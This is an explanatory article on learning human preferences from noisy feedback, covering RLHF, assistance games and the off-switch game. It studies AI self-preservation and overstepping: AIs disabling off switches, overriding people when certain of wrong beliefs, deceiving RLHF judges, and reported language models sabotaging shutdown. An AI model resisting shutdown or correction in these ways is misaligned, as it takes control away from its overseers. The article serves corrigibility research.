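# Learning what people want from imperfect feedback: preference uncertainty, bounded rationality and aggregation in value alignment

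## Preferences, feedback and the standard model of a noisy chooser

Value alignment is the task of building AI systems that pursue the goals people actually have. Those goals are hard to write down correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for cleaning up dirt, earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Since around 2000, researchers have worked on systems that instead learn the goal from what people do, which of two results they pick, and when they stop the machine.

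To learn what people want from their feedback, a system needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's wants and beliefs produce the behaviour the system observes. This assumption matters because people make mistakes. A system that assumes every choice is correct will learn the wrong preference when a user picks the worse of two answers, while one that treats every choice as a likely mistake will learn very little. The usual compromise is to model the person as a noisy chooser, who mostly picks the better option but errs more often when the options are close in value.

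### Rewards, policies and preferences

A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how good it is by someone's standards. A policy gives the probability of each available action in every situation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) apply both terms to chatbots in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. The prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the reward function scores how good the response is for that prompt.

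A preference is a ranking of options. A person prefers A to B if her reward function gives A the higher number, but she may still choose B. Bounded rationality means choosing as well as limited time, attention, memory and knowledge allow. Someone comparing two long answers late in the day may click the wrong one by accident, but such accidents roughly cancel out over many comparisons. She may also overlook factual errors whenever the prose is smooth. These mistakes consistently favor smooth prose, so collecting more of her choices increases confidence in the wrong conclusion.

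### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for training language models on people's preferences. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides it into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the policy. A well-documented early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

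OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the dataset, with roughly 33,000 prompts, yielded far more comparisons than prompts.

The team then trained a reward model, a network that estimates a reward function from the feedback. They removed the last layer of a language model and had it output a single score for each prompt and response. Training adjusted the network to give the higher score to the response the labeler preferred in each pair.

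In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model's policy so that its responses scored well on the reward model. The team added a penalty for moving far from the starting policy because the reward model is only an estimate, and as Liu and colleagues explain, a policy that optimises it without restraint may exploit its weaknesses instead of improving. Ouyang and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on responses that labelers wrote themselves. They count that as step one and combine collecting feedback and fitting the reward model into step two, so descriptions of RLHF do not always list the same three steps. The labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

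A later method, Direct Preference Optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It still relies on the same assumption about how people choose.

### The noisy chooser in symbols

That assumption is the Boltzmann model. A Boltzmann-rational chooser who faces a set of options picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

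where r is the person's reward function and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The rationality parameter β measures how closely choices track reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, errors all but disappear. For two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap multiplied by β. Put the other way round, the gap times β equals the log odds of choosing A, the logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a forerunner of InstructGPT that worked on summaries of Reddit posts, used its reward model in just this way, to predict the log odds that labelers would judge one summary better than another. Standard RLHF leaves β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. (Several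 RLHF papers use the letter β for the strength of the penalty in the last step, which is a different quantity.)

If A is better than B by 1 and β = 1, the person chooses A 73% of the time. A learner can use Bayes' rule to infer the preference from the choices. Suppose it starts with even odds between two hypotheses, "prefers A by 1" and "prefers B by 1". A choice of A has a probability of 73% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, so each choice of A multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 73/27, or about 2.7. After three choices of A, the odds are 20 to 1, which is a 95% belief that the person prefers A. With β = 0.2, each choice multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and three choices raise the belief to 65%.

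| β | Chance of choosing the better option (gap of 1) | Belief in "prefers A by 1" after three choices of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

The rows use the same evidence and differ only in the assumed β. A learner that assumes β = 1 when the person's true β is 0.2 will be much too confident in its inferences.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a derivation of the Boltzmann formula that connects it to bounded rationality. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some amount ε on average. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, meaning that it builds in the least further information. A larger ε gives a smaller β. This is a respectable argument for using the formula when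 nothing else is known, but the formula leaves out most of what bounded rationality covers. It makes the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the reward gap and β, so larger mistakes are always rarer than smaller ones, and it cannot represent a person overlooking a fact.

Comparisons also can't fully determine a person's rewards, however many a learner has. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so only differences in reward can be learned. The formula also depends only on β multiplied by the gap, so a careful person with a mild preference (β = 1, gap 1) chooses with the same probabilities as a careless person with a strong one (β = 0.2, gap 5). For a single person this is often harmless, since multiplying all her rewards by five does not change which option is best. It matters when a system weighs her reward against something else, such as the RLHF penalty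 or another person's reward. More seriously, the ambiguity extends beyond scale, because someone who reliably chose the worse option would look just like someone with the opposite preferences.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

People give feedback by comparing pairs of options, but also by demonstrating, correcting, giving instructions and switching the robot off. Jeon and colleagues showed that one formula can cover all of these if each piece of feedback is treated as a reward-rational choice, meaning a choice from a set of options in which the person approximately maximises reward. The designer has to specify the set of options C, which may be implicit if the person never saw a list, and a grounding function ψ, which links each option to a behaviour of the robot. The grounding function is needed because a reward function scores behaviours, not button presses or sentences. The probability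 of choosing c is then proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))).

In a comparison, the set contains the two behaviours shown, and the grounding function leaves them unchanged because they are already behaviours. The grounding function is just as trivial for a demonstration, but the set is much larger because it contains everything the person could have demonstrated. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a room containing a rug. If the person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns something about the rug but nothing about the goal. If she demonstrates that path instead, the robot learns about both, because she has also chosen it over every path that never reaches the goal.

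In this framework, pressing "off" carries information about reward because it is a choice between two options, pressing the button and doing nothing. Doing nothing grounds to the behaviour the robot was about to carry out. Pressing the button grounds to the same behaviour up to that moment, followed by standing still. A press therefore counts as choosing standing still over carrying on. With β = 1 and even odds between "carrying on is worse by 1" and "carrying on is better by 1", a single press raises the probability that carrying on is worse to 73%, exactly as a choice between two chatbot answers would.

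The weak point is the implicit set of options, which Jeon and colleagues warn the learner may get wrong because it never observes the options a person had in mind. For example, if she did not know about the off switch, the fact that she didn't press it doesn't show that she approved.

If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function, a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. Later studies examined what each type of feedback contributes. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) expressed demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops as comparisons between behaviours, and measured how many reward functions remained possible after each. Demonstrations left the fewest after five queries, because one demonstration rules out many alternatives at once, but comparisons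 left the fewest with unlimited data, because they can rank any behaviour against any other. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model for each of six types and found that no single type was consistently best across ten simulated tasks, although feedback that described groups of similar situations generally did best.

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) fitted one reward function to four types of feedback at once (demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops), with a formula for each. In their model, a rating depends on which of several cut-off points the reward falls between, and a person becomes more likely to stop the robot as its shortfall from the best behaviour builds up. On a small grid world with a cliff, where random behaviour scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100, the joint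 model's policy also scored 100. Averaging separately trained reward models reached only 55. The joint model kept at least 90% of its performance when the researchers corrupted the comparisons, the ratings or the stops, but corrupting the demonstrations cut it to between 38% and 50%. Programs generated the feedback in all three studies, so these encouraging results are evidence that the formulas combine well, but little evidence about whether people behave as the formulas assume.

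### The assistance game

In the methods described so far, the person gives feedback and the machine learns from it afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a framework in which the two act together, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and most later work calls an assistance game. The person and the AI share the person's reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. The AI does not take on the person's desires as its own. For example, a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee should help her get it without starting to want coffee itself.

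In symbols, the game has states s, actions aᴴ for the human and aᴿ for the AI (R for robot), and a parameter θ that stands for what the person wants. At the start the game draws a state and a θ from a distribution P₀(s, θ) that both players know. The human sees θ and the AI does not. In every round t both act, both see what the other did, and both receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The next state then follows from the current state and the two actions. Each player aims for the highest expected value of

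Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a stripped-down version that shows the structure well. The human sees θ and acts, the AI sees only her action and responds, both collect the reward, and a new round begins, possibly with a new θ.

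The formula does not reward teaching or learning directly, but both arise because a better-informed AI earns more reward for the human and itself. The human's action both earns reward now and signals what she wants, and these aims can conflict. The quickest way to make coffee, for example, may be a poor way to show somebody how to make it. What a signal conveys also depends on her policy as a whole, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies as a distinctive feature of assistance games. The AI learns something different from the same action depending on whether she is acting as though she were alone or trying to teach. The game therefore still needs a model of the human, and the Boltzmann formula is a common choice.

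*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with RLHF. In RLHF, a reward model fitted to human judgements scores the policy, so the policy can raise its score by deceiving the judges. In an assistance game, the AI's score depends on the true reward, so the AI gains nothing from deception and has a reason to ask when it is unsure. This holds in the formal game, but a real system never receives the true reward as a number and has to work from its model of the person.

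### Uncertainty, noise and disagreement

Suppose A won 73% of its recorded comparisons with B. A figure below 100% can have three different causes, which are easily confused.

More data reduces the learner's uncertainty about what a person wants, but not the noise in her choices. After three choices of A in the example above, the learner gave a 5% probability to the wrong hypothesis. After a hundred choices from the same person, that probability would be negligible, provided the human model was right. However well the learner knows what she wants, at β = 1 and a gap of 1 she will still pick B about 27 times in the next hundred. Clearer questions or more time to choose might reduce her errors.

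Disagreement within a group can look the same as noise in one person's choices. Suppose that, of a hundred people who never make a mistake, 73 always choose A and 27 always choose B. A reward model fitted without data on who made which choice will have a gap of 1, the same as for the one noisy person, and will treat 27 people's firm preferences as mistakes. The agreement rates that developers report do not distinguish error from disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, labelers with identical preferences who each erred 16% of the time would produce that rate. So would labelers who never erred but split 84 to 16 on every question.

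A common refinement gives each annotator a separate β, which captures differences in care or expertise but still assumes that everyone has the same reward function. Liu and colleagues argue that the central difficulty is deciding what to estimate, which comes first and can't be settled statistically. The options are an average across people, a separate reward function for each group or person, or a compromise that no group would find terrible.

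The noisy-chooser model therefore leaves four questions open. The first is whether anyone can infer wants from behaviour at all, when the same choices fit many combinations of wants and errors. The second is whether uncertainty about the reward makes an AI behave better in general, for example by accepting being switched off, or only when its model of the person is accurate. The third is how much information the feedback channel has to carry, given that people overlook things and can say only so much. This channel is the whole path from what a person wants to what the AI observes. The fourth is whose preferences count when people want different things.

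## The off-switch game: when uncertainty about preferences makes an AI defer

An AI with a fixed goal usually has a reason to keep people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found that this reason disappears when the AI works towards a person's goal and is unsure what that goal is, provided the person is good enough at deciding when to stop the AI.

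### The game and the proof

The AI is considering a single action, which is worth U to the person. She knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over the values U might take. The AI moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, for example by disabling the off switch first. The person gets U.
- Switch itself off. The person gets 0.
- Tell the person what it plans to do and wait. She either lets it go ahead and gets U, or switches it off and gets 0.

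As in any assistance game, the AI picks the option with the highest expected value for her. Suppose she is rational, meaning here that she always makes the choice that is better for her. She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting gives her whichever is larger, U or 0. Writing E for the average over the AI's beliefs, acting is worth E[U], switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is never the worse choice, because

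E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This holds because max(U, 0) is always at least U, so its average is at least E[U]. It is also never below 0, so its average can't be either. If the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives, however confident the AI is that the action is good.

For example, let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The difference of 4 is the expected harm she prevents.

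Waiting is worthwhile only because her decision depends on U. If lightning stopped the AI half the time regardless of U, leaving itself exposed would be worth 1 (half of 2), and the AI would do better to protect itself. An AI that treats the person as this kind of random disturbance therefore has a reason to disable the switch.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability p. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p. This beats acting only while p is below 0.4. A more confident AI tolerates fewer mistakes:

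| AI's probability that the action is worth +10, not −10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting | AI waits while p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10p | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10p | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10p | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10p | 0 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the AI defers only while it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Once the AI is certain it is right, it has no reason to defer to a person who has any chance of being wrong.

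Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it is supposed to do, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for any belief, and for a person whose error rate differs between good and bad actions. Their formula implies that when acting looks better than switching off, the AI waits if

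P(bad) · P(she stops it, if bad) · loss > P(good) · P(she stops it, if good) · gain

The left side is the expected harm she prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit she blocks. Both depend on the size of the stakes as well as the probabilities. If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01, the AI defers to a person who errs up to about 9% of the time. If the possible loss is only 10, that limit falls to 1%. A small chance of disaster can keep a confident AI deferring to a fallible person, but only if the AI's estimates include that chance.

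The formula also implies that, in this situation, the AI has a reason to bypass her only if she might wrongly stop it. Waiting for someone who approves every request is never worse than acting without her, but her approval doesn't prevent any harm.

The original paper used the Boltzmann model for the erring person, which makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise. At β = 1 and stakes of 10, she would err about once in 22,000 decisions, and β would have to fall to about 0.04 before her error rate reached the 40% at which the first AI in the table stops waiting. (The paper's own β runs the other way, with 0 for a perfect chooser.) If the AI's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting over the next-best option is

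σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(override)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. The first term is large when the AI is unsure and her decisions track what is good for her. The second term is the AI's expected loss if her decisions were random, and it grows with the strength of the AI's opinion and with how often she overrules it.

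A designer who makes an AI as unsure as possible also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives one noisy reading of a customer's U before it moves. Customers got the most value when the robot's uncertainty was exactly what Bayes' rule prescribed. Inflating that uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but reduced the value customers got, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

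### Learning from stated preferences

The off-switch game takes the AI's beliefs about U as given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also model how the AI forms those beliefs. They treat the problem as a signalling game, in which one player with private information sends a message and the other responds to it. They first proved the results in a conference paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).

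The message is a set of comparisons between options. The AI uses it to estimate the person's reward function with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each option an estimated value and a margin of error. It then looks for an option x that might improve on the status quo, o. In customer service, for example, o might be refunding a customer immediately and x might be asking her to send the product back for inspection. The AI can carry out x, leave o in place or defer to the person, who then either allows x or switches the AI off and keeps o.

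The authors model bounded rationality in two ways. In the noise model, the person adds a random error to the value of each option and picks whichever then looks better. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so she chooses x over o with probability

Φ((r(x) − r(o)) / (√2 · σ))

where r is her reward function and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. This is nearly the Bradley-Terry model with a slightly different curve. For a gap of 1 and σ = 1 she picks the better option 76% of the time, against 73% under Bradley-Terry with β = 1.

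The discernibility model has no randomness. The person always recognises the better option if the gap exceeds σ. Otherwise she can't tell the two apart and declines to choose, and if the AI has deferred to her, her indecision incurs a small penalty.

For the noise model, the results depend on whether the person errs and whether the AI is uncertain:

| | AI is certain | AI is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
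| Person never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Person's choices are noisy | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if the uncertainty is large enough relative to the noise |

The top right cell is the earlier inequality with o in place of switching off. For the bottom left cell, suppose the AI is certain that x is worth 1 and o is worth 0. If it defers to a person who picks x 76% of the time, it expects 0.76, whereas acting would give it 1. Any mixture of a better and a worse option is worth less than the better one, so an AI that is certain which option is better has no reason to defer to a person who sometimes picks the worse one. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a noisy chooser, but not sufficient.

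The discernibility model's result is milder than the paper's summary suggests. A person who recognises every gap wider than σ makes no mistakes about those gaps, so an AI that is certain of her preferences loses nothing by deferring to her on them. Deference fails only for narrower gaps, where less is at stake.

The proof depends on how certain the AI is, whether or not it is right. A system that produces a single best estimate, with no margin of error, acts as though it were certain. The usual RLHF reward model is such a system, since it outputs one score per response. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, a single-estimate learner never deferred. Three learners that approximated the full range of uncertainty did defer and behaved much alike, so even a rough account of uncertainty was enough. The simulated people followed exactly the noise model that the learners assumed,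 so this result is more a check on the theory than evidence about real users.

### Honesty and the cost of messages

Benavoli and colleagues show that a person in this game gains nothing by exaggerating or lying in her message to the AI, even if she knows the AI will act on it. Her message affects the outcome only when the AI decides alone. The AI then picks whichever option it estimates to be better for her, so a false message can only lead it to pick the worse one.

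Noisy choosers are an odd exception. If x is better but a person knows in advance that she would mistakenly pick o, then by that mistaken judgement she would do best to mislead the AI into agreeing with her. The paper expects honesty to be the better strategy over repeated games but leaves the proof to future work. It also accepts that deception may arise when several people share an AI.

So far, the AI could ask without penalty. If every message carries a penalty, deferring incurs more of it than acting because it requires one more message. An AI that is certain what a rational person wants was indifferent between the two, so even a tiny penalty now makes it decide alone. An uncertain AI defers only if the expected benefit exceeds the added penalty. In the example with stakes of 10 and a person who never errs, deferring gains 4 at a belief of 0.6, 1 at 0.9 and 0.1 at 0.99. If each question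 carries a penalty of 0.5, the AI stops asking once its belief passes 0.95. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who values her role as supervisor should not penalise an AI for contacting her.

### After the AI has learned enough

In these models, an AI defers because it is uncertain about what people want, and learning reduces that uncertainty. An AI that has learned all it can from people may have no doubts left, and then it has no reason to let them stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised this objection against Russell's research centre at Berkeley under the name "the problem of fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, discusses the dispute.

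One reply is that an AI that has correctly learned what someone wants no longer needs to ask. Adam Gleave, who wrote *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) with Rachel Freedman, allows that this may be fine, but points out that an AI could also become certain of the wrong thing. It could then explain away any protest as a mistake. If it is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream and you beg for chocolate, it may conclude that you are embarrassed about your plain tastes and serve vanilla.

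*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an AI might not value learning, and that even one that does might not learn people's actual preferences. Benavoli and colleagues reply to the second point that their model already allows people to state the wrong preference. This reply covers only random errors, not consistent ones such as a bias towards smooth prose. They concede that it is an open problem how an AI should keep updating its beliefs and whether it will use Bayes' rule to do so.

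### When the AI starts from the wrong beliefs

The proof compares expected values under the AI's own beliefs, so it protects the person only if those beliefs are sound. Suppose a good action is worth 10 to her and a bad one −10, and the action has a 60% chance of being good, but the AI puts the chance at 99%. If she errs 10% of the time when deciding whether to allow it, the AI will act without asking. Her expected value is then 2, but it would have been 5 if the AI had waited for her decision.

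*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error could make things worse. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the AI believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe action is worth, so the AI takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. She loses 50 one time in twenty, an average loss of 2.5 that the other cases can't make up because no outcome is worth more than 2.

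Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty AI is still uncertain and still learns from her instructions, but every value it considers possible is higher than 0, the value of switching off. For uncertainty to help, the possibilities the AI considers must include the truth. Alexander's essay describes an extreme case, an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only about the color.

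Carey then tries several repairs. If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and press the switch if the AI disobeys, which gives her an expected value of 0.9. This works until the faulty AI finds a way to avoid the switch. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working AI shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the AI would lose by shutting down removes its reason to avoid the switch, but then even the slightest benefit from avoiding it, such as reusing its parts, gives the AI a reason to do so.

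Testing the AI's model against the person's behaviour can also fail. Under one proposal, the AI follows orders for a trial period and then defers permanently unless its model has predicted those orders well. Carey describes an AI that classes a good action and a bad one as the same because it cannot tell them apart. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test and then performs the bad action every time.

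Gleave replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that, as far as he knows, Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors never believed the original game solved this problem. This is a fair defense of assistance games, but an off switch is meant for cases where something else has already gone wrong, and for that purpose Carey's recommendation is more convincing. He proposes a shutdown module that is small enough for programmers to verify and works even if the prior and the reward function contain serious errors, in an AI that has no incentive to remove it.

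The original proof also assumes that the AI has no relevant information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption.

### Repeated decisions and the price of asking

Freedman and Gleave examine how a small change to the game's rules affects corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In the original game, the AI makes only one decision, so it gives up no future opportunities by switching off. Suppose instead that the game lasts 100 rounds and the AI has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the person tells it to switch off. The AI correctly infers that this action is bad, but the other might be good and 99 rounds remain, so it stays on to propose the other.

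In this case the person can only say "go ahead" or "switch off", so the AI can't tell whether she objects to the one action or wants it to stop for good. Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which means "don't do that, but stay on". A person who thinks another action may be worthwhile will say "wait". The AI can therefore infer from "switch off" that nothing else is worth proposing, and it has no reason to disobey.

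Human error also becomes a larger problem over many rounds, because people find long plans harder to judge than single actions. If the AI knows this, it will give their instructions less weight. It could submit small, simple steps for approval, but then it would have to ask much more often. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless. When asking has a downside, the best policy is sometimes to act without asking, which counts as incorrigible under the strict definition.

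Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured by how the disobedient AI behaves in their examples. It typically pauses, gathers information or does something cautious, and it is unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Their reassurance depends on the AI having well-calibrated uncertainty, which Carey's faulty AI lacks.

### Giving shutdown instructions priority

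Benavoli and colleagues also propose a way to make an AI obey a shutdown instruction without relying on its uncertainty about the task. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues (2025) in which several language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their work.

Giving an AI a bonus for obeying a shutdown command doesn't reliably make it obey, because any finite bonus can be too small. If obeying earns a reward of 100 and each completed task earns 10, an AI with more than ten tasks left does better by staying on. An infinite bonus would outweigh all differences between tasks, so the AI could no longer tell a good job from a bad one.

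The paper instead uses a lexicographic ordering, which ranks the AI's options first by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and considers the value of the task only to break ties. No number of completed tasks can outweigh disobedience, but the AI still chooses the most useful option among those that comply. The rule also applies to an instruction to stay on, so the AI has no reason to shut itself down. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that Nayebi (2025) likewise uses a lexicographic framework to secure corrigibility without any uncertainty about preferences.

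Strict priority suits shutdown instructions better than it suits most other rules. An AI that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive a car, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. An instruction to shut down is clearer, and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for example by keeping a pilot on board to take over from the autopilot. The model assumes that people make no mistakes when they give this instruction, so the noise affects only their judgements about the task. It does not show how to build this priority into a trained system. It also has no time dimension, so it does not cover an AI that accepts a worse outcome now to gain control of the shutdown button later.

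## Assistants that learn the goal while helping: from cooperative games to Minecraft

A person can stop an assistant with an off switch, but an assistant that works alongside her also has to learn what she wants as it helps, mostly from what she does. The older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from someone's behaviour on the assumption that she acts as if nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a person who behaves this way is often not the best teacher.

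### A demonstration chosen to teach

In their example, a person needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. She goes first and makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

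Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is. Making one of each is therefore better when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

The team also simulated a robot learning which parts of a grid are rewarding. A demonstrator acting as an expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. When the demonstrator acted to inform the robot, it visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot estimated the rewards more accurately and behaved better after informative demonstrations than after expert ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the expert assumption on purpose.

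### Turning two players into one

Games in which players hold private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, so the game can be treated as a problem for a single coordinator who sees everything except θ. Each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". The person's action then reveals something about θ, and the coordinator updates its belief.

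The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which a single agent acts without seeing the full state. The full state consists of the world state and θ. The robot can therefore act optimally by tracking only the current world state and its belief about θ.

The difficulty is that four possible human actions and ten possible goals give 4¹⁰ rules, or more than a million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed most of this work in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because the person knows θ, the planner can use the robot's response to each of her actions to calculate what she would do for each θ, without trying every rule. In a small cooking game with three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The method also works for a person who makes mistakes,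 provided her choices depend on the long-run value of each action.

The coordinator is a mathematical device based on the assumption that the person and the robot can agree on their strategies beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program the person.

### Acting to be understood

People do something similar without an agreement. A teacher picks examples that will make the point, and a pupil takes them as examples picked for that reason. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built this into the assistance game. Their human is pedagogic, meaning that she chooses actions partly for what they will tell the robot. Their robot is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets her actions as chosen in that way. In symbols, with b for the robot's belief,

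P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · b(θ)

The upper line is the Boltzmann formula with the immediate reward replaced by Q, the total reward the pair can expect from here on. The lower line is Bayes' rule. Q depends on what the robot will believe next, and that belief depends on Q, so the two have to be solved together.

Malik and colleagues give an example of the resulting behaviour. A sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat, and a soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot begins with meat, which both recipes need. If the person wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing. This wastes her turn, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich because she would otherwise have prepared tomatoes. If she had prepared bread, the robot could not have told which recipe she wanted,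 since both use it.

Fisac and colleagues calculated how often a pair would finish the right dish out of four:

| Person's rationality | She acts as if alone, robot assumes so | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Communication helps little when the person is very noisy, but a great deal when they are less noisy. These figures assume that both sides follow the same convention, and there may be more than one. For example, pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", and either works as long as both players settle on the same meaning.

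### When only one side reasons this way

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mismatch does more harm. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and must work out whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person, who isn't trying to teach, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

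Now suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to one third. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because it assumes the person is teaching, and a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If she was teaching, the literal robot has updated in the right direction, but too little. The pragmatic robot may be certain of something false if she wasn't.

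This holds in any game where both players receive the same reward. Write U for that reward, H₀ and R₀ for the literal person and robot, and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic person and pragmatic robot. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has three steps: R₁ is the best response to H₁, H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₀ is the best response to H₀. It follows that reading too much into a person's actions is never better than reading too little.

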